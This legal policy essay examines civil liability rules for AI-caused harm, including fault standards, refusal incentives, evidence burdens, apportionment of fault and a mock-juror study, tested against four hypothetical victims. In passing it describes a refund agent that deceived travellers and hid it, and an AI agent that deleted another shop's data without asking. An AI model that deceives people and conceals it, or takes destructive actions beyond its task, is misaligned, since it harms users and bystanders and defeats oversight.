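The American Law Institute, whose legal summaries judges often follow, announced a project on AI in 2024. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* limits the project to bodily injury and property damage. It excludes defamation, privacy and copyright because they raise their own legal questions and separate projects already cover them. Those limits make sense for a body with several projects under way, but a legislature that adopted them and passed nothing else would leave out all four hypothetical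 victims.

The AI LEAD Act goes to the other extreme by counting financial loss, damaged reputation and distress in general as harms. Ramakrishnan, one of the two scholars leading the American Law Institute's project, thinks duties this general would reach too far. If a programmer teaches a teenager to code and the teenager uses the skill for online fraud, a general duty to avoid enabling financial loss would let the victims sue the programmer. A general duty to avoid causing distress might make OpenAI liable to users who grieved when it withdrew its GPT-4o model.

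He proposes a narrower duty, covering only conduct that would be a serious wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it. He points out that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that a developer makes the agent, whereas an employer only hires its staff. He would also consider a duty covering false offers from a business's customer-service model, and notes that a few courts have entertained a general duty of care over people's reputations.

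This approach fits the refund agent that lied to travellers better than it fits the four invented cases. The chatbot that called the contractor a fraudster made a mistake, so he would need the duty over reputations. The traveller would need the one over false offers. Neither would help the applicant or the voters. A statute could cover more of them with a short list:

- damage to reputation;
- money lost by relying on what a business's own chatbot says about that business;
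- a job, home or loan lost through discrimination; and
- a vote lost through a knowingly false statement about how or when to vote.

Keeping the list short excludes some people who are harmed, such as someone who pays a tax penalty because a general-purpose chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, but it also avoids the open-ended liability that worried Cardozo.

### A fault standard for each kind of harm

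Over several centuries, tort law has moved from many specialized rules towards one general standard of care. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that AI needs a more varied approach, in which negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute applies depending on the use and the harm. They admit that tort law may not be able to apply such different rules to what looks like a single subject.

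**Dangerous systems.** Strict liability makes most sense for physical harm from highly dangerous systems, because nobody may know which precaution would have worked. Extending it to every injury would be expensive. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If the company must also insure against the same injuries, its customers pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices, which leaves them worse off unless the extra safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs. This argument applies to the pastor's hospital bills, but much less to the contractor or the applicant, since few people have insurance against a false accusation or an unfair rejection.

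Liability for false statements that AI systems make about people should probably keep defamation law's fault requirement, and the Constitution largely requires it. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states can't hold publishers liable for defaming private people unless the publishers were at least somewhat at fault, though courts disagree about whether this covers purely private matters. Requiring fault means that some innocent people will bear their own losses because the company took reasonable care.

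A legislature could be stricter about what a business's chatbot says about the business itself, such as an airline's fares, because the business can easily check that information. Ramakrishnan doubts that current contract or agency law holds a business to an offer its model makes because of a malfunction, so a statute could require the business to honour the statement or pay the difference. If the statute protected only reasonable reliance, a customer who tricked the chatbot into offering a $5 ticket could not enforce the offer.

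**Bias.** Disparate impact law is a good fit for biased scoring because nobody has to prove what a developer intended or which line of code went wrong. Employers would object that they could be liable for a gap between groups that they neither wanted nor knew about, and some might go back to human reviewers, whose bias is harder to measure. Liability for every gap would be too strict, since almost any selection method produces one, but the existing defence for job-related requirements answers most of this objection. For the 56-year-old applicant, Congress could clarify that the age statute covers job applicants and let her win by identifying a fairer method that works as well.

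A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, would apply one rule to every case. Weil explains that the developer would be liable if the victim proved that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had whatever state of mind a jury would infer from the same conduct in a person.

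That works well for the refund agent but is harder to defend in the contractor's case. A jury would probably infer that a person who made up a fraud conviction knew it was false, so the developer could be liable for a deliberate lie even though nobody lied, and however careful the developer had been. *Gertz* would be a serious obstacle. The bill would also do little for the applicant, because giving older people lower scores generally violates a discrimination statute rather than tort law.

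Having several standards would create disputes about which one applies. Lawyers could describe the pastor's case as bad advice, a badly designed product or the unlicensed practice of medicine, and a different rule would apply to each. Courts already let plaintiffs plead more than one claim, so these disputes seem manageable.

### Answers that companies would stop giving

Broad liability could make chatbots less useful. Suppose a chatbot's answers about safe doses of medicine prevent $10 million of harm to its users a year, cause $2 million of harm through mistakes and misuse, and earn the company $500,000. If the company must pay for all the harm, it loses $1.5 million a year by answering, so it will train the chatbot to refuse these questions. The public then loses $8 million a year in net benefits. Under negligence, the company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented,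 so it has much less reason to block the answers.

Weil would subsidize the benefits of AI instead of relaxing liability. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change whether a company answers questions about doses, because a company with a $5 million grant would still save $1.5 million by refusing them. Only a payment tied to particular kinds of answer would help, and he doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it. He also expects strict liability to push companies away from consumers, some of whom have mental-health problems, and towards business customers.

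Legal complaints seem to have already made one chatbot refuse to name certain people. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to produce certain names, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and the law professor Jonathan Turley. Hood had threatened to sue over the false bribery story, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI then added a hard-coded filter on his name. According to Ars Technica, similar complaints probably explain the other names, though OpenAI didn't respond to its questions. The filter protected Hood, but it also blocked answers about anyone else called Brian Hood, and it didn't stop the falsehood everywhere. Willison (2024) found that it affected only ChatGPT's consumer apps and not the interface that software developers use. This happened under existing law, so keeping a fault requirement wouldn't prevent every refusal.

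A New York bill, S7263, would create a much broader incentive to refuse. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that it targets "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice of law or certain other professions if a person gave it. Anyone who suffered a loss could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and notifying users that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. Companies that only license the technology would be exempt. Dechert reports that the bill reached its third reading in the state Senate on March 4, 2026, but still needed to pass both chambers.

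The bill would help a tenant who lost her home because a chatbot misstated the law. But Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins. A cautious company would withhold any answer close to that line, including many correct ones for people who can't afford a lawyer.

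The danger that liability will lead to refusals is greatest when most of an AI system's benefit goes to people other than the company running it. An airline that switched off its fares chatbot would lose the savings that led it to install the chatbot, so it has good reason to fix errors instead. An employer that uses screening software has the same incentive. The risk of refusals is therefore a good argument for requiring fault when a general-purpose chatbot answers questions, but a weak argument against stricter rules to protect travellers and job applicants.

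In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball suggests other ways to limit liability. Companies that follow agreed best practices could be protected from lawsuits. Or AI systems could negotiate a contract for each customer that sets out who pays for which harm, and companies that took part would be protected from tort claims. The contracts could include payments to outsiders. A reader replied that an injured outsider has no contract with the developer, and that leaving the loss with him is also a policy choice. The reply is convincing in the contractor's case, because what he gets would depend on somebody else's contract.

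### When the evidence is inside the company

Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. The jury could infer negligence from that alone, without expert testimony. Courts already allow a similar inference for the kinds of accidents that usually result from negligence. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. One of his reasons is that many of the experts who could testify have ties to the big AI companies.

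For the contractor, the milder version could replace a $40,000 expert because an invented conviction is an obvious malfunction, though a jury could still decide that the company had been careful. The stronger version would help him more but would be easier to challenge under *Gertz*, because a company that couldn't prove it had been careful would pay even if it hadn't been at fault. Either version could also encourage weak claims, since language models make obvious mistakes even when the developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

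A low score looks the same whether or not it is biased, so the applicant can't rely on an inference from a malfunction and needs records instead. A statute could require employers to tell applicants which tool assessed them, and require employers and developers to keep selection rates by age, sex and race. If they failed to keep the figures or refused to disclose them, the court could presume a disparity, much as the EU presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. Routine figures required by law would also be harder to keep confidential than the bias tests that Workday ran through its lawyers. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since employers would have to collect or estimate sensitive facts about applicants. Smaller firms would also find the record-keeping burdensome.

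Disclosure rules could also discourage companies from looking for problems. To counter this, Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who lose a lawsuit should pay extra if they had not taken reasonable steps to find and report the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. For hiring software, requiring companies to record the same few figures every year seems more promising, because they couldn't avoid the requirement by choosing not to look.

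### Small losses and losses that everyone shares

To be worth bringing, a $600 claim needs a larger award or more plaintiffs. A sensible compromise would be to allow group claims when many people got the same wrong answer, and a modest fixed sum plus legal fees when they didn't. Given Illinois's experience with fingerprint scans, a legislature should allow only one payment per person and cap the total. For ordinary mistakes, the New York bill provides neither group claims nor a fixed sum. It allows only actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful, so somebody who lost $300 would have little reason to sue.

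Federal law protects arbitration clauses, which limits what a state can do about group claims. Public officials can sometimes sue despite these clauses. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop the EEOC from suing his employer and seeking money for him. A state attorney general could probably sue the airline on behalf of its customers in much the same way.

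Public enforcement is also the only realistic remedy for a loss that a whole county shares. An estimate that a fake message kept 200 unidentified people at home is useless to any one voter, but an agency could use it to set a penalty. A narrow law on voting procedures, of the kind Judge Mendez suggested, would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. But officials may use public enforcement to pursue their opponents, or may not act at all. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact shows how quickly enforcement can change with the government, so a legislature should let private people sue wherever there is an identifiable victim.

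Damages for near misses should stay in a separate part of the law, since Weil's formula would give someone like the contractor nothing. If every defamation claim could turn into an argument about human extinction, small cases would take longer and insurers would struggle to set premiums. The refund agent's victims should still be able to claim near-miss damages, because the agent deceived people and hid the deception. A judge could require some evidence of deception before letting the jury hear arguments about catastrophe.

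### Dividing the fault

In most negligence cases with several careless parties, the jury gives each a percentage of the fault and the state's rules turn those percentages into money. Suppose a small web-hosting firm offers its customers an AI agent that a large developer built. A restaurant owner tells the agent to fix his slow website. It deletes files to make space, including the records of an electronics shop on the same server, which loses $100,000. The jury divides the fault as follows:

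- 20% to the developer, because the agent didn't ask before deleting files;
- 30% to the hosting firm, the deployer, for giving the agent access to everything;
- 40% to the restaurant owner, the user, for a careless instruction; and
- 10% to the shop, the victim, for keeping no backup.

The hosting firm and the restaurant owner have no money, so only the developer can pay.

| Rule | What the shop collects |
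|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 |
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence, with unpaid shares divided again | $66,667 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 |

Because the shop had no backup, it recovers nothing under contributory negligence, but loses only $10,000 of its claim under comparative negligence. The shop then bears the $70,000 that the hosting firm and the restaurant owner can't pay if liability is proportionate, while the developer bears it if liability is joint and several.

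The rule in the third row spreads the missing $70,000 over everyone else who was at fault. The developer's share was twice the shop's, so it pays two-thirds of the shortfall, or $46,667, on top of its own $20,000. A California court approved a similar division in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983).

Many states use a threshold instead. For example, a victim may recover nothing if she is at least 50% at fault, or a defendant may owe the whole award only if it is at least 51% at fault. In this case, the 50% bar would not affect the shop, but the 51% rule would limit its recovery to $20,000.

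Proportionate liability seems fair to a company that played a small part, but it also rewards developers for selling through deployers that have no assets, because victims then bear the deployers' share of the damage. Joint and several liability removes that advantage and gives developers a reason to check who uses their systems. However, a firm with a minor role could have to pay for everyone else's carelessness, which would be hardest on small firms. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would help under either rule. A legislature could also let the victim collect first and leave the developer and deployer to settle by contract who finally pays.

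### How mock jurors reassigned the AI system's blame

These rules all begin with percentages from jurors, who may want to blame the AI system itself, as 36% of the mock jurors did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases, all with a $100,000 loss:

- a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping;
- a man with kidney disease followed a friend's AI diet plan and the friend's own advice to fast;
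- an AI system revealed an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded; and
- an AI agent deleted a shop's data, as in the example above.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned some of the rules for dividing damages and gave their percentages once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would owe.

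Participants blamed the AI system far more often when its output had contributed to the harm. They assigned it some blame in about 40% of the responses on the leaked novel, but under 10% of those on the diet plan. It made little difference how much planning, self-control or feeling they saw in the AI products they use every day.

Three participants happened to divide the blame for the leaked novel the same way at first, with 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the system's 15% in different ways. The table shows how much the victim could collect if the user had no money.

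| New split (victim, company, user) | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the top row gave the AI system's whole share to the company. The one in the middle row kept the other three parties' shares in roughly their original proportions, so the victim and the user each took on a little more. The one in the bottom row shifted blame from the company to the victim and the user.

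Whether the middle row counts as a shift depends on the measure. If the baseline is that the company absorbs all of the AI system's share, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). If the baseline is that everyone's share grows in proportion, blame shifted to them in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors treat the victim or the user more harshly once they can no longer assign blame to the AI system. The higher figure is more relevant to a legislature that thinks a company should be liable for its AI system as an employer is liable for its staff.

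Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single unintended harm. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted blame to a user who couldn't pay. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution, and the EU's product liability directive imposes joint and several liability on companies liable for the same damage. The researchers accept that the rule could burden smaller AI companies and slow innovation.

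The experiment found little sign that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay for everyone, as critics might fear. Among responses from participants who had learned a rule with a threshold, 3.9% crossed it between the last two phases, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. But some participants who crossed it gave doubtful reasons. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, after assuming, with no basis in the case, that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe.

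The proposed rule doesn't help when blame moves to the victim, as the bottom row shows. Blame went to the victim alone in 24% of the responses that had blamed the AI system. A more direct solution would be to let jurors assign a share of fault to the system and add it to the company's. Courts do this with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. For AI, this would make a company pay for some harm it couldn't have prevented, so it would be a limited form of strict liability.

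The experiment gives these proposals only limited support. All the participants had university degrees, and none discussed the case with other jurors. Few people crossed a threshold, so a larger effect is still possible. For the 51% rule, the results are consistent with an increase of up to about 15 percentage points in findings that favour the victim. The researchers also didn't tell participants who could afford to pay, whereas real jurors may guess that a famous AI company is rich. In all four cases, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

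### The four cases under two regimes

Suppose one state adopts only a catastrophe law, with strict liability for disasters, compulsory insurance and near-miss damages, and leaves existing claims unchanged. A second state adds to that law the short list of losses, a separate standard for each harm, the malfunction inference, and duties to keep and disclose records. It also adds one fixed payment per person, legal fees for successful plaintiffs, joint and several liability, and public enforcement.

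| Victim | Catastrophe law only | Who pays under the wider law | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Can sue for defamation, but the case costs more than his $12,000 loss | The company that built and runs the chatbot | The false answer, a clear malfunction, and that it cost him the job |
| Traveller | Has a good claim against the airline, but little reason to bring it | The airline | What the chatbot said, that she reasonably relied on it, and her $600 loss |
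| Applicant | Has an uncertain federal age claim and little evidence | The employers and the tool's developer | That the tool scored her, and that it disadvantaged older people |
| Voters who got the message | Have only the existing robocall and voting-rights claims | The sender | That they got the message, and that the sender knew the date was false |

The contractor gains most from not having to hire an expert. He still needs the homeowner to testify that she hired someone else because of the chatbot's answer. He would lose if the company convinced the jury that it had been careful. Contractors whose customers choose someone else without saying why would never know to sue.

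The traveller's claim would become simple. The airline would owe her $600 or the fixed sum, whichever was larger, and could try to recover the money from its software supplier. If she had no screenshot, the airline would have to produce its record of the conversation. A traveller who had asked ChatGPT about the same fare would probably still recover nothing, because OpenAI would not have been describing its own business.

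The applicant's case would remain the hardest to prove. The records might show no disparity, or the employers might show that the score measured something the job required. Even if she won, she couldn't show that she would have got a particular job. A court could award a fixed sum or the value of the lost chance. If she had a one-in-ten chance of a job that would have paid her $50,000 more, the lost chance would be worth $5,000. She could collect the award from the employer or the developer. An employer in another state might be beyond the law's reach, and her federal claim would still depend on Congress and the courts.

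Voters who received the message could each claim the fixed sum without proving that it had kept them at home. Someone who stayed at home because a neighbour repeated the false date would get nothing. The company whose tool cloned the official's voice would usually owe nothing, unless it had been careless about a known misuse. A penalty would punish the sender on behalf of the county, but no payment would restore people's trust in the election. If the sender was abroad or nobody could identify him, the voters would be no better off than under the catastrophe law.
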